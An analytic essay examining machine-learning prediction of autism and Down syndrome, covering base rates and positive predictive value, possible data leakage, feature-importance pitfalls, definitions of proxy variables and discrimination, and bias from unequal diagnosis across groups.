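Rahman and colleagues used an Israeli health insurer's files on the parents of 1,397 autistic children and 94,741 other children. Of their 89 predictors, 86 described prescriptions. The paper's outline of the method lists the other three as the difference between the parents' ages, the number of different medicines they took, and their socioeconomic status. Elsewhere the paper also lists age itself as a predictor, but these three already bring the total to 89, so the age gap may have been the only form in which parental age entered the models.

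The researchers trained a logistic regression (a weighted sum of the predictors), a neural network and a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. They trained each model on 80% of the records and tested it on the other 20%, repeating this ten times. Because autistic cases were rare, they added synthetic ones to the training data but not to the test data. The models averaged an AUC of 0.71 and a PPV of 43%, but the PPV ranged from about 34% for logistic regression to 57% for the random forest.

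The estimate that nearly 4% of the test records were affected follows from the other published averages. If p is the affected share, then

accuracy = sensitivity × p + specificity × (1 − p).

An accuracy of 0.9562, a sensitivity of 0.2993 and a specificity of 0.9818 imply that the share of cases among the test records, p, was 0.0375, compared with 0.0145 among the children in the data. The number of couples supports the idea that each test record represented a couple. An autistic child was born to 1,207 couples and 34,912 had none, so 3.3% of couples were affected. Unaffected couples had 2.7 children each on average, and counting each couple once shrinks the unaffected group much more than the affected one.

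If each test record was a couple, the positive predictive value of 43% is the share of flagged couples who have an autistic child. Parents of a newborn would want to know the chance that their baby is autistic, which is closer to the 20% calculated from the base rate among children.

In *Age of machine learning*, a review of autism prediction, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) quote the 43% without a base rate, so a reader could easily take it as the chance that any flagged child has autism.

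The models' real accuracy could also be lower than their test results. Rahman and colleagues filled in missing data with a method that used the child's autism status. If they did this before setting the test records aside, the filled-in values would contain information about the outcome being predicted. To check whether missing data distorted the results, they added a predictor that marked incomplete records, and the AUC hardly changed. That check would not detect whether the filled-in values contained information about autism status.

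They also retrained the models without the mother's medicines, and again without the father's. The AUC fell both times. They report no such test for the age gap, so its own contribution is unknown.

A much larger study suggests that family background can support only weak predictions. *Predicting neurodevelopmental disorders using machine learning models and electronic health records* (Rajagopalan and Tammimies, 2024) reviews 32 models, including one trained on Danish registers with 26,840 autistic people and about 1.67 million others. That model used the parents' ages and education, family medical history and facts about the birth, and its AUC was only just above 0.6. A Thai model that also included both parents' ages had an AUC of 0.91, but its other predictors included symptoms that clinicians had observed, and its data came from only 139 children at one hospital.

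### Adding the child's own record

Plain logistic regression on the Israeli well-baby records matched the main model's AUC of 0.86, so the accuracy came more from the records than from the algorithm. The clinics did not routinely record the father's age, and Ben-Sasson and colleagues suggest that the mother's age may partly stand in for it.

The main model's PPV was 0.6%. *Predicting autism traits from baby wellness records*, also published in 2024, covers 12,846 autistic and 591,989 other children, and an older mother was again among the main predictors. The AUC was lower, at 0.81, but 7.3% of the flagged children were autistic, about twelve times the share in the other study. Most of the difference comes from the base rate, since 2.1% of the children in the second study had a diagnosis, compared with 0.15% in the first, where the records missed many diagnoses. At a base rate of 2.1%, the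 first model's sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of about 8%.

The 2025 Israeli study *Differentiating Transient From Persistent Developmental Delays in a Nationwide Infant Cohort* describes models that use the mother's age, marital status, employment and education, along with the baby's milestones at 9 to 12 months. The developers left out ethnicity and socioeconomic status, partly to avoid bias, although a mother's education and employment carry much of the same information.

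The Korean study has the highest accuracy of all, but its results are not believable. Heo and colleagues used 20 predictors, nearly all of them known by the time of the birth, and report an AUC of 0.997 for a random forest and 0.561 for logistic regression. The forest's accuracy of 0.996, sensitivity of 0.989 and specificity of 1.000 are consistent only if about a third of the test records were of autistic children, whereas 1% of the children were autistic. The researchers may have copied the autistic children's records before dividing the data into training and test sets. Copies of the same record would then appear in both, and a random forest can classify a test record correctly because it was trained on a copy. The logistic regression result is oddly low, because boys made up 77.3% of the autistic children and 50.5% of the others, so sex alone should give an AUC of 0.63.

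### How much one demographic predictor adds

The direct way to measure a predictor's contribution is to retrain the model without it, which is called ablation. None of these autism studies reports an ablation of parental age, but one did it for sex. In *Machine Learning Prediction of Autism Spectrum Disorder From a Minimal Set*, Rajagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a model, AutMedAI, on 28 parent-reported facts about 30,660 participants in SPARK, an American autism research project. Half of the participants were autistic. The most influential predictors included eating problems and the ages at which a child first smiled, used short phrases and built longer sentences. The AUC was 0.895 with sex as a predictor and 0.885 without it. Among 11,936 people who joined the project later, the AUC was 0.790 with sex and 0.781 without it.

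Sex alone would have had an AUC of 0.65 in the training sample, where 78% of the autistic participants and 49% of the others were male. It added only 0.01 because the other predictors had already done most of the sorting. A rough formula describes this effect. Let z be the number for which Φ(z) equals the AUC, so that an AUC of 0.5 has a z of 0. If two sources of information are independent within the affected group and within the unaffected group, and both follow normal curves of equal spread, their squared z values add up:

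z² (both) = z² (first) + z² (second).

For AutMedAI, z is 1.254 with sex in the model and 0.373 for sex alone. Removing sex should therefore leave √(1.254² − 0.373²) = 1.197, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.884. The measured AUC without sex was 0.885, although sex has only two values and is far from normally distributed.

The same calculation gives a rough estimate of what the mother's age adds to the Israeli model. The full model has a z of 1.080 and the mother's age has a z of 0.17, so without her age the AUC would fall from 0.860 to about 0.857. The loss would be larger in a weaker model, with an equally informative predictor adding about 0.01 at an AUC of 0.71, the level Rahman and colleagues reached. These losses may be overestimates, because the mother's age is related to other predictors in the Israeli model, such as caesarean and early births, which would make up for part of its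 contribution.

AutMedAI's article names no parental-age predictor, and testing one on its SPARK data would probably show even less benefit. SPARK recruits autistic people with their families, so many of the non-autistic children are likely to be siblings of autistic ones. Siblings usually have the same parents, whose ages at the two births differ only by the years between them.

Adding parental age to a model can barely change its AUC and still correct a calibration error for a small group. If 2% of the children of mothers aged 25 to 29 are autistic, the Danish odds ratio implies about 3.1% for mothers of 40 and over. A model with no direct or indirect information about the mother's age would understate the risk for the older mothers' children by about a third, but there are so few of these children that correcting the error would hardly change the overall ranking. Whether parental age is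 worth including therefore depends partly on whether a clinic wants a good ranking of all children or accurate probabilities for the children of the oldest parents.

In Down syndrome screening, the mother's age matters more to the ranking as well. *A Hybrid Artificial Intelligence Approach for Down Syndrome Risk Prediction* (Yalçın, Aslan and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier models trained on 90,532 women, fewer than 1% of whom had an affected pregnancy. The models used the mother's age, weight and ethnic origin, the fluid at the back of the fetus's neck and two substances in the mother's blood, and had AUCs between 0.970 and 0.982. If we take 0.975 for the full model and 0.78 for age alone, the rough formula gives 0.964 without age, so the model would put 3.6% of pairs in the wrong order instead of 2.5%.

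Yalçın and colleagues' own model does not use the mother's age. It converts four measurements from each of 958 pregnancies into a barcode image, which a neural network analyses with up to 100% accuracy. But the outcome label was a risk category (high, medium or low), so the model learned to reproduce a screening result. The high-risk category contained 196 women, although only 18 had an affected pregnancy. Standard screening calculations start from the mother's age, so her age may have influenced the label even though the model never received it.

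### Positive predictive values outside the study sample

AutMedAI's most striking figure is a PPV of 96% among the newer SPARK recruits. Of these, 10,476 were autistic and 1,460 were not, so 88% of the sample had the condition. Flagging everyone would have given a PPV of 88%. The model flagged 8,262 autistic people and 305 others, a sensitivity and specificity of 79% each. The article cites a 2023 estimate that 2.78% of American children are autistic. At that base rate the PPV is

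(0.789 × 0.0278) / (0.789 × 0.0278 + 0.209 × 0.9722) ≈ 0.10.

In a population screen, about nine in ten flagged children would be unaffected. Rajagopalan and colleagues also report a positive predictive value adjusted for the imbalance in the sample, but at 73% it is still far higher than such a screen would achieve.

The Vietnamese Down syndrome data have the same problem. Of the 7,076 pregnancies in the hospital's records, 1,035 (14.6%) were affected, whereas a study in the city of Da Nang found about 14 affected babies per 10,000 live births. Do and colleagues trained 24 models on different combinations of test results and reported PPVs from 23% to 69%. The highest came from a first-trimester random forest, which flagged 11 of 19 affected pregnancies and 5 of 214 unaffected ones. Its PPV would be about 3% at the Da Nang rate. That estimate is uncertain because it depends on only five false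 positives and because Down syndrome is more common in early pregnancy than at birth.

| Model | Affected share of the test records | Reported PPV | Base rate in the wider population | PPV at that base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, average of three models | 3.75% (implied) | 43% | 1.45% | 20% |
| AutMedAI, newer recruits | 88% | 96% | 2.78% | 10% |
| Do and colleagues, random forest | 8% | 69% | 0.14% | 3% |

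These calculations optimistically assume that sensitivity and specificity would stay the same in the wider population. The women in Hanoi had all had amniocentesis, and the families in SPARK had volunteered for autism research, so neither group closely resembles the people a screening programme would test.

High accuracy is just as easy to misread when few people are affected. The Vietnamese random forest classified 94% of its test pregnancies correctly, but a rule that never flagged anyone would have been right for 92% of them. That model apparently used only two blood markers and the fluid measurement, not the mother's age. The best first-trimester model that added her age and further ultrasound results was 93% accurate. These results can't settle whether age helps, because the two models were tested on different sets of pregnancies, with only 19 and 15 affected.

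### Why an importance score is weak evidence

When researchers haven't run an ablation, they often rely on feature importance scores, which rank predictors by how much a trained model uses them. The mother's age ranked third of 20 in the Korean study, and the age gap between parents was among the top predictors in Rahman and colleagues' random forest. Both scores come from a method that favours certain kinds of variable.

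A decision tree repeatedly splits the records in two, for example into children of mothers above and below 34. A predictor's Gini importance is the total amount by which splits on it make the groups more uniform in outcome. At each step the tree tries every possible cut-point and keeps the best, so a variable such as age, with dozens of cut-points, has more chances than sex, with one, to produce a split that looks good by chance. *Bias in random forest variable importance measures* describes this bias in simulations where none of the variables predicted the outcome. In *The revival of the Gini importance?*, Nembrini, König and Wright (2018) offer a corrected version of the measure.

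The Korean ranking looks like an example of this bias. The mother's body mass index before pregnancy scored highest (0.37), followed by socioeconomic status on a 20-step scale (0.22) and the mother's age (0.17). Sex scored only 0.07. Yet the average body mass index was 20.9 in both groups, and sex separates the groups better than the mother's age does (AUC 0.63 versus 0.55). Body mass index could still matter if very low and very high values both raise the risk, as Heo and colleagues report for girls. But that would not explain why sex, the clearest difference between the groups, ranks below the mother's age.

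Ben-Sasson and colleagues used a different method, SHAP, which divides each prediction among the predictors. A predictor's share is the average change in the prediction when it is added to different combinations of the others. Each of the three rounds of training produced a list of the top 20 predictors. Of the 24 predictors that appeared on any list, 15 appeared on all three, including older maternal age.

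SHAP rankings can be unreliable when predictors are correlated. If two predictors carry much the same information, one trained model may rely on the first and an equally accurate model on the second. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that, with such predictors, no ranking can at once reflect the model faithfully, stay the same after retraining and put every predictor in order. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% showed unstable rankings. In a simulation in *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* (2025), where some predictors were more strongly correlated than others, tree-based importance scores ranked pure noise above the variables that determined the outcome.

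Ablation can also mislead when predictors are correlated. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) reports simulations in which removing a predictor that mattered made little difference when a strongly correlated one remained. Mothers' and fathers' ages had a correlation of 0.72 in the sequencing data that Taylor and colleagues used. A model that contains both might lose almost no predictive performance when either is dropped, and much more when both are. A small loss therefore shows that the model can do without the variable as long as the others stay in, but not that the variable is unrelated to the disease.

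A predictor's apparent importance also changes with the people in the sample. In *Evaluation of the Diagnostic Performance of Prenatal Screening Markers for Down Syndrome*, from the Turkistan region, the main factors were the mother's age and the fluid at the back of the fetus's neck, and two blood markers had no significant association after adjustment for the other factors. Among the Iranian women who had amniocentesis, the same two blood markers separated affected pregnancies better than the mother's age or the fluid measurement. The biology of Down syndrome is the same in both places, but the women who reached the clinics, and their reasons for going, probably differed.

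Even a correct and stable score would show only how the model uses a variable, not whether the variable causes the disease. Rahman and colleagues make this point about medicines, which may predict autism because they reflect the parents' inherited predisposition. Heo and colleagues, however, list mutations, epigenetic changes and exposure to toxins as possible reasons for the association between the mother's age and autism, and conclude that understanding the predictors is crucial for prevention. Their scores cannot distinguish these explanations from inherited liability or easier access to a diagnosis. Their data also left out the father's age, and adding it would probably lower the score for the mother's age without any change in the mothers or their children.

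## What makes a variable a proxy

In the Israeli well-baby records, children with older mothers were more likely to receive an autism diagnosis. The clinics did not routinely record fathers' ages, so part of what the model learned from the mother's age may have been about the father. If so, the mother's age was a proxy, meaning a recorded variable that carries information about something else, its target, that is not recorded or that the model does not use. The same variable can have several targets. Sloan and Warner (2019) note in *The Proxy Problem* that developers turn to proxies when they cannot observe the target or cannot afford to.

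Some proxies stand in for an unmeasured cause of the disease, as a woman's age stands in for the condition of her eggs in Down syndrome screening. Others stand in for membership of a social group. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (Fagan, 2025) describes a lending model that ignores race but turns applicants down because they attended a particular high school, which may closely track race. Measuring the eggs directly would improve the screening, but measuring race directly would only make the lender's discrimination more precise.

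Many predictors are both relevant to the disease and correlated with group membership. The gene variant that causes sickle cell anaemia is more common in some racial groups than in others, so a genetic test for it carries information about race. But a model would use the test because the variant causes the disease.

The outcome label can also be a proxy, for example when a diagnosis or a medical bill stands in for illness. Solon Barocas separated this problem from proxies among the predictors in a Simons Foundation lecture, *What Is a Proxy and Why Is It a Problem?*

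### Why deleting an attribute does not remove its information

If a hospital deletes the race column from its records, other columns still carry much of the same information. Similarly, a person's name or browsing history can reveal their gender. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) uses the term redundant encoding for this and concludes that deleting the attribute does not make a model fair.

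Several predictors together can reveal which group a person belongs to, even if each reveals little on its own. If ten predictors each separate two groups with an AUC of only 0.60 and are independent within each group, the formula for combining sources of information gives a joint AUC of 0.79. With thirty such predictors, it is 0.92.

A model can also treat groups differently without inferring which group anyone belongs to. If a disease is more common in one group, any sufficiently accurate model will reproduce the difference, as *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) points out. In the earlier Danish example, autism was about one and a half times as common among children of mothers aged 40 or over as among children of mothers aged 25 to 29. A perfect model would flag the children of the older mothers about one and a half times as often, even if it had no information about the mothers' ages.

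With medical images, there may be no demographic column to delete, because the information is in the image itself. Sharma (2026) recounts in *Shortcut or Overlap?* that by 2021 researchers had trained neural networks to predict age and sex from photographs of the retina. In 2022 Judy Gichoya and colleagues trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays and other radiographs. A year later, Ben Glocker and colleagues found that a foundation model for chest X-rays, a large network that others adapt to particular tasks, encoded sex and race and performed unevenly across groups.

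Sharma's own tests cover age and sex but not race. A foundation model turns each image into a list of numbers, called features, and a simple classifier can be trained to predict a trait from them. Using features from three models applied to chest X-rays, such classifiers identified the patient's sex with an AUC of at least 0.99 and explained 68% to 85% of the variation in age.

Sharma then removed age and sex from the features with a method that provably prevents any linear classifier (one that uses a weighted sum) from recovering them. The performance of linear classifiers fell to chance. But for one retinal model, a small neural network still predicted whether a patient was 60 or over with an AUC of 0.721, compared with 0.722 before the removal.

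### Formal definitions and where they fail

A model's inputs may contain information that plays no part in its predictions. In *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, Tschantz (2022) therefore separates whether a variable can reveal a target from whether the model uses that variable. Researchers have defined proxies by either property, by both, or by why the two are connected.

**Association.** On the simplest definition, a variable is a proxy for a target if the two are statistically associated. Whether a variable is a proxy then depends on the population and on the other predictors. Tschantz imagines a variable that is unrelated to the target worldwide, strongly related in the United States, unrelated in Georgia and strongly related in Atlanta. As for other predictors, the language a family speaks at home does little to predict whether they are immigrants until one knows the country they live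 in.

*On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) builds this dependence into a logical definition. One variable is a proxy for another if, in some context, knowing the first lets you infer the second. This definition handles the language example, but it counts even more variables as proxies. The sickle cell test would still be a proxy for race, although its main connection is to the disease.

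*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) sets two conditions for a proxy. An intermediate result inside the model must be strongly associated with the sensitive attribute, and changing that result must change the model's output. The association must hold in both directions. If a gym has separate changing rooms for men and women, a locker's number reveals its user's sex, but a person's sex does not reveal their locker number, so the choice of changing room is a proxy and the locker number is not. Datta and colleagues argue that without the two-way requirement, the definition would rule out most machine-learning models, because their inputs taken together can usually predict any attribute.

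They measure the association between an intermediate result X and an attribute Z as

d(X, Z) = 1 − (H(X|Z) + H(Z|X)) / H(X, Z).

H(X|Z) is the uncertainty about X that remains once Z is known, and H(X, Z) is the uncertainty about X and Z together. The measure d is 1 for a perfect proxy and 0 for an unrelated variable. The scale is demanding. If two groups are of equal size and a postcode flag matches a person's group nine times out of ten, d is only 0.36.

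The definition can catch a disguised proxy. Suppose a bank offers loans to people in mainly White postcodes and balances its figures with offers to people who have shown little interest in borrowing. Offers are then equally common in both races, so a check of the outcomes would miss that the program still sorts postcodes by race. To detect this, an auditor needs access to the program itself. However, Tschantz objects that the definition would also count a gym member's changing room as a proxy for sex in a model that predicts which exit the member will use, though sex has little to do with that prediction.

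**Causal effect.** Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, start from a diagram of what causes what. A proxy is a variable that the sensitive attribute affects, directly or indirectly, and that the analyst decides should not affect the prediction. A model is free of proxy discrimination if, for any two values p and p′ of the proxy,

P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′)).

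R is the prediction, and do(P = p) means setting the proxy to p, as in an experiment, rather than observing people who already have that value.

Deleting the proxy may not satisfy this condition. Suppose each extra point on a neighbourhood deprivation score raises blood pressure by 0.5 units, and a heart disease model adds 2 points of risk for each unit of blood pressure. Moving to a neighbourhood one point more deprived then adds 1 point to a person's predicted risk, although the model does not use the deprivation score. To cancel this effect, developers would have to add the score to the model with a weight of −1. That would usually be a mistake in medicine, because it would subtract risk that the patient has.

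Kilbertus and colleagues also allow for resolving variables, which the attribute affects in a way that the analyst accepts as fair. Women once had a lower overall admission rate than men at Berkeley because they applied to more competitive departments. Someone who accepts department choice as a resolving variable would see no discrimination in that gap. Blood pressure could be a resolving variable in a heart disease model. The data cannot determine whether a variable should count as resolving. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that the data cannot always determine the causal diagram either, since different diagrams can produce identical data.

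Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz define a proxy as a variable that would no longer predict the outcome if the model also had the target. *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard* (Hellman, 2025) illustrates this with an insurer that is barred from using genetic tests but uses membership of a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease. Membership is a proxy because it predicts claims only because members tend to have the gene. In lending, postcode is not a proxy for race on this definition, because it also reflects wealth and would predict repayment even after adjustment for race. Hellman considers this a flaw in the definition, since lending by postcode can exclude Black and Latino borrowers just as effectively.

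Other definitions depend on history or motive. On a historical definition, postcode is a proxy for race if past discrimination explains why the two are correlated, but the Facebook group would not count as a proxy. Under US constitutional law, the test is whether the decision-maker chose the variable because of its link to the group. In 1979 the Supreme Court upheld a Massachusetts hiring preference for veterans, more than 97% of whom were men, because the legislature had not adopted it to exclude women. A learning algorithm has no such motive, so on this definition machine learning would involve almost no proxies.

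Three examples show how much the definitions disagree:

| Definition | Sickle cell gene test, for race | Postcode in lending, for race | Mother's age in an autism model, for father's age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any association | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two-way association and influence | Hardly, since most people in every racial group lack the variant | Yes, if the model sorts postcodes by race | To some degree |
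| Effect of the target | No, ancestry lies behind both | Yes, if race affects where people live | No, neither age causes the other |
| Predicts only through the target | No | No | No, only partly |
| Link explained by past discrimination | No | Yes | No |

### What a mother's age may stand for

Ben-Sasson and colleagues suggested that the mother's age stands in for the father's, and the Danish odds ratios allow a rough test of this. On a logarithmic scale, adjusting for the father's age removed about two-fifths of the association with autism for mothers aged 40 or over, while adjusting for the mother's age removed only about a fifth of it for fathers aged 45 to 49. Each age is partly a proxy for the other, the mother's more than the father's. A clinic could remove this uncertainty by recording both.

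Education and income are harder to separate from parental age. People who study for longer tend to have children later, so the mother's age is partly an effect of her education and could be a proxy for it under the causal definition. But the mother's age is not an effect of the father's, even though the two are correlated, so the causal definition misses the proxy that Ben-Sasson and colleagues suspect, which is the mother's age standing in for the father's.

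The mother's age could also be an effect of inherited liability, if people who carry more of it have children later. Using her age as a proxy for that liability would not make a risk model less accurate, because the child's extra risk is real.

The autistic children in the Israeli records had 13.7 clinic visits on average and the others 11.4, a standardised difference of 0.7. If visits followed a normal curve, their number alone would give an AUC of 0.69, compared with 0.57 for the mother's age. Some of the extra visits must result from parents' worries about the child, but frequent visits also give nurses more chances to notice and record autism. If older mothers bring their children more often, a model that uses their age will partly predict who gets a diagnosis, whether or not autism is more common among their children.

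The mother's country of birth shows how unreliable such a variable can be. A diagnosis was recorded for 0.48% of children whose mothers were born in Russia, 0.36% of those whose mothers were born in Ethiopia and 0.13% of those whose mothers were born in Israel. Earlier research had found lower rates among immigrant families in Israel, including Ethiopian ones. Ben-Sasson and colleagues list biological risk, stress, poor prenatal care and clinicians' biases as possible reasons for the differences. A model trained on the older records would have lowered these children's predicted risk when it should have raised it.

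Race, postcode and insurance type are more like country of birth than like the mother's age in Down syndrome. Race can stand for ancestry, income, experience of discrimination or quality of care, and the mixture varies from place to place. A postcode reflects race, wealth and physical exposures such as polluted air. Insurance type depends on a person's job and income, and can change within weeks while their health stays the same. In autism, unlike in Down syndrome, no known mechanism explains most of the association with the mother's age, so her age is more like a postcode.

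### Proxies in an emergency triage test

Language models can pick up proxies from ordinary sentences. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (Zhang, 2026) tested this with gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model now well behind the strongest ones. The model rated the urgency of emergency patients on the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5.

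Zhang took 220 real patient records from a public hospital dataset and chose 32 variables that should not affect urgency, such as insurance, housing, neighbourhood crime and time of arrival. Each variable had one favourable and one unfavourable sentence. For insurance, the favourable sentence might say that the patient has comprehensive private cover, and the unfavourable one that the patient has no insurance and tends to delay care because of the cost. The model rated each patient with no added sentence, with the favourable one and with the unfavourable one.

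The average rating differed significantly between the two sentences for three quarters of the 32 variables, when chance would produce a difference for only one or two. Some variables moved the rating in the same direction whichever sentence Zhang used, which suggests that the rating depended more on the mention of the topic than on the sentence's meaning.

Arrival by ambulance shows how such a reaction could affect racial groups differently. The model treated it as a sign of greater severity, and in the hospital's data White patients were more likely to arrive that way than equally urgent Black patients. Zhang concludes that the model may give White patients higher priority, but infers this from these two findings rather than from a measured difference in ratings by race.

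Some of the test's sentences still contain medical information, despite Zhang's efforts to remove it. A patient who has delayed care or left hospital within the past two weeks may well be sicker, and a nurse could reasonably take that into account. The prompt also stated each patient's race, which made a substitute for it unnecessary. The results therefore show that irrelevant details can change a rating, but not that the model used them to infer race.

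### Separating demographic reliance from shared biology

A disease model may lose accuracy when researchers remove age from its inputs, for two possible reasons. A glaucoma model, for example, may have been using age as a shortcut, rating an older person's eye as more likely to have the disease whatever the eye's condition. Or glaucoma and ageing may change the optic disc in similar ways, so removing the signs of age also removes signs of the disease. Sharma's study tries to distinguish between these explanations.

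Sharma tested six foundation models on two sets of retinal photographs and one of chest X-rays, in twelve combinations of model and disease. Removing age and sex from the features lowered the AUC in all twelve. For glaucoma, the AUC fell by 0.032 to 0.090 in PAPILA, a small retinal dataset whose healthy volunteers were younger than its patients, and by 0.008 to 0.022 in a larger retinal dataset. For an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, it fell by 0.013 to 0.026.

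Sharma then paired each diseased patient with a healthy one of the same sex and within two years of age. Age and sex no longer predict the disease in such pairs, so a shortcut should stop helping, while shared biology should still matter. Any removal lowers accuracy, so Sharma also removed randomly reassigned ages and sexes and counted only the additional loss. Each test used twenty different pairings.

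Matching on age alone left a small but consistent loss in four of the twelve combinations, which could have been mistaken for shared biology. When Sharma also matched on sex, that loss disappeared, and every remaining loss was within 0.001 of zero. PAPILA had only 79 pairs, too few to match on sex, but its losses had already disappeared after matching on age. Sharma concludes that all twelve original losses came from demographic shortcuts.

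That conclusion is firmer for the chest X-rays than for the retinal photographs. To check that the test could detect shared biology, Sharma artificially shifted the features of diseased patients toward older age. A shift of half a standard deviation produced a measured loss of 0.024 for chest X-rays but only 0.007 for retinal photographs, because the classifier rebuilt much of the missing signal from other features. The test cannot reliably detect losses below about 0.005, so it could have missed moderate shared biology in the retina.

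Some uses of age are justified. Sharma regards a shortcut as a fairness problem because it would flag healthy older patients. Down syndrome screening also assigns a higher risk to older women with unaffected pregnancies, but it does so deliberately, because age raises the risk by a known amount. PAPILA, by contrast, exaggerated the link between age and glaucoma through its choice of volunteers, so a model that learned the link there would overestimate it elsewhere. Further training on PAPILA raised the correlation between the glaucoma score and age in healthy eyes from 0.26 to between 0.47 and 0.50, while the AUC stayed at about 0.83, so someone who checked only the AUC would have missed the change.

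### If every predictor is a proxy

Nearly every variable has some association with race, sex or income, so a sceptic could say that every predictor is a proxy for something and that calling it one is no criticism. Tschantz accepts much of this. A strict ban on proxies would "disallow almost all classification", and none of the definitions gives a clear cut-off. Tschantz would still use the term for a group of related concerns, which become more serious as the association gets stronger, the model relies on it more and the groups' results differ more.

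Hellman replies that people use the word "proxy" in two senses. In the descriptive sense, calling one variable a proxy for another means that the two are connected and implies no criticism. In the normative sense, calling postcode a proxy for race means that a lender who uses postcode should have to justify doing so as if the lender were using race. The normative claim needs its own argument about why race deserves protection, and the lender might still be able to justify using postcode. Datta and colleagues divide their method the same way, with software finding the proxies and people then judging which uses are acceptable.

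Fagan treats proxies as a matter of degree and argues that if two models perform about equally well, a court should prefer the one whose variables together reveal less about the protected group. This test needs no cut-off, but it doesn't cover cases where the more accurate model also reveals more.

A mother's age is a proxy in the descriptive sense in both of its main uses, predicting Down syndrome and predicting autism. In Down syndrome screening it stands in for the condition of her eggs, and a clinic can justify using it by showing how the risk rises with age. If her age predicted autism diagnoses mainly because older mothers were richer, a clinic that used it to decide which children to assess first would be favouring children from richer families. The clinic would then have to defend using her age as it would defend using the family's income.

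## When the recorded diagnosis stands in for the disease

A person gets a recorded diagnosis only if they are ill, a clinician recognises the illness and someone enters it in the record. Leaving aside healthy people who get a diagnosis by mistake,

recorded rate = true rate × chance of a diagnosis if ill.

A model trained on diagnoses estimates how often a disease is diagnosed. If ill people in one group are less likely to get a diagnosis, the model will underestimate that group's risk more than it does for other groups. Researchers call this error label bias.

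Suppose a disease is equally common in two groups of 10,000 children, but doctors find twice as many of the cases in group A:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Children with the disease | 200 (2%) | 200 (2%) |
| Chance of a diagnosis if ill | 80% | 40% |
| Recorded cases | 160 | 80 |
| Risk that the model learns | 1.6% | 0.8% |

The model's predictions match the recorded rates overall and within each group, so it is perfectly calibrated to the label. But the predictions are a fifth below the true rate of disease in group A and three-fifths below it in group B. If a clinic refers every child with a predicted risk of 1% or more, it will refer all of group A and none of group B.

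Testing the model on new records will not reveal the error, because doctors missed the same kinds of cases there. The error may even raise the model's test score. If the group is the model's only predictor, the AUC is 0.58 for recorded diagnoses but only 0.50 for the disease itself. The recorded rate alone also isn't enough to work out the true rate. A recorded rate of 0.8% could come from a true rate of 2% with 40% of cases diagnosed, or from a true rate of 1% with 80% diagnosed.

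Even when researchers know who is really ill, the AUC can fail to show that a model underestimates how common a disease is. *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (2026) reports simulations with an underserved group whose illnesses often went undiagnosed. In one scenario, a model trained on the incomplete diagnoses had an AUC of 0.71 in that group, the same as that of a model trained on complete diagnoses. But 33% more people in the group had the disease than the first model predicted. A method that estimates the missing diagnoses reduced this excess to 20%.

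### Missing diagnoses in the Israeli autism data

Ben-Sasson and colleagues estimate that their population contained at least ten times as many autistic children as the well-baby records showed, so an autistic child had, on average, at most about a 10% chance of being labeled autistic in those records. Some children were diagnosed later, and others had a diagnosis that nobody reported at a well-baby visit.

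The recorded autism rate was 0.21% for children born in 2016 and 0.07% for those born in 2019. The data ended in December 2021, when the youngest children had just turned two, and the average age at a recorded diagnosis was a little over three. Most autistic children born in 2019 had therefore not reached the usual age of diagnosis. The researchers retrained the model without the children born in 2019 and its AUC was stable, but the older children's labels were incomplete too.

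Differences by the mother's birthplace are harder to interpret, because the records fit a difference in how common autism is and a difference in how often it is diagnosed equally well. The recorded rate was 0.48% for children of mothers born in Russia and 0.13% for children of mothers born in Israel. If the true rate was 1.5% in every group, about ten times the recorded average, then 32% of autistic children in the first group and 9% in the second had a recorded diagnosis. If instead autistic children in both groups had a 10% chance of a recorded diagnosis, the true rates would be 4.8% and 1.3%.

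Ben-Sasson and colleagues offer several explanations. Clinicians' biases would change the chance of a diagnosis, while the others, such as biological risk and stress, would raise the true rate. Neither kind easily explains why only 3 of the 8,802 children of mothers born in North America had a recorded diagnosis, when 11 would have had one at the rate for children of Israeli-born mothers. Perhaps these families more often sought assessments elsewhere, and the results never reached the well-baby file.

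### Who gets an autism diagnosis

To measure unequal diagnosis, researchers need to find autistic children who have no diagnosis. Durkin, Maenner and colleagues (2010), in *Socioeconomic Inequality in the Prevalence of Autism Spectrum Disorder*, used data from an American surveillance programme. Clinicians read the school and medical records of eight-year-olds with signs of developmental problems and decided whether each child met the criteria for autism, with or without an earlier diagnosis. In 2002 and 2004 they identified 3,680 autistic children in a population of 557,689, and a third of them had no previous diagnosis.

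The researchers divided the population into thirds by neighbourhood poverty. Their rates, relative to the middle third, imply the shares in the last column:

| Neighbourhood | Rate of autism with an earlier diagnosis | Rate of autism found only by chart review | Share of autistic children with an earlier diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest third | 0.65 | 0.78 | 61% |
| Middle third | 1 | 1 | 65% |
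| Richest third | 1.35 | 1.09 | 70% |

A model trained on the earlier diagnoses would learn that autism was 2.1 times as common in the richest third as in the poorest. Chart review reduced the ratio to 1.8. Part of the remaining gap may be real, but chart review misses children whom no school or clinic ever evaluated, and they may be more common in poor areas. The absence of a gap among autistic children who also had an intellectual disability supports this possibility, since their difficulties are harder to overlook.

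These figures are over twenty years old, and the pattern differs between countries. *The Diagnosis of Autism*, a review, reports more recorded autism among richer families in the United States but among poorer families in Europe. It attributes the difference to Europe's universal health care and the financial support a diagnosis can bring there. In British samples, *Rates of family history of autism and ADHD varies with recruitment approach* found no evidence that richer families obtained diagnoses more easily. *Sociocultural factors associated with detection of autism*, an Australian study, links high income to earlier diagnosis. Earlier diagnosis alone can distort a label if researchers follow the children for only a few years, as they did in Israel.

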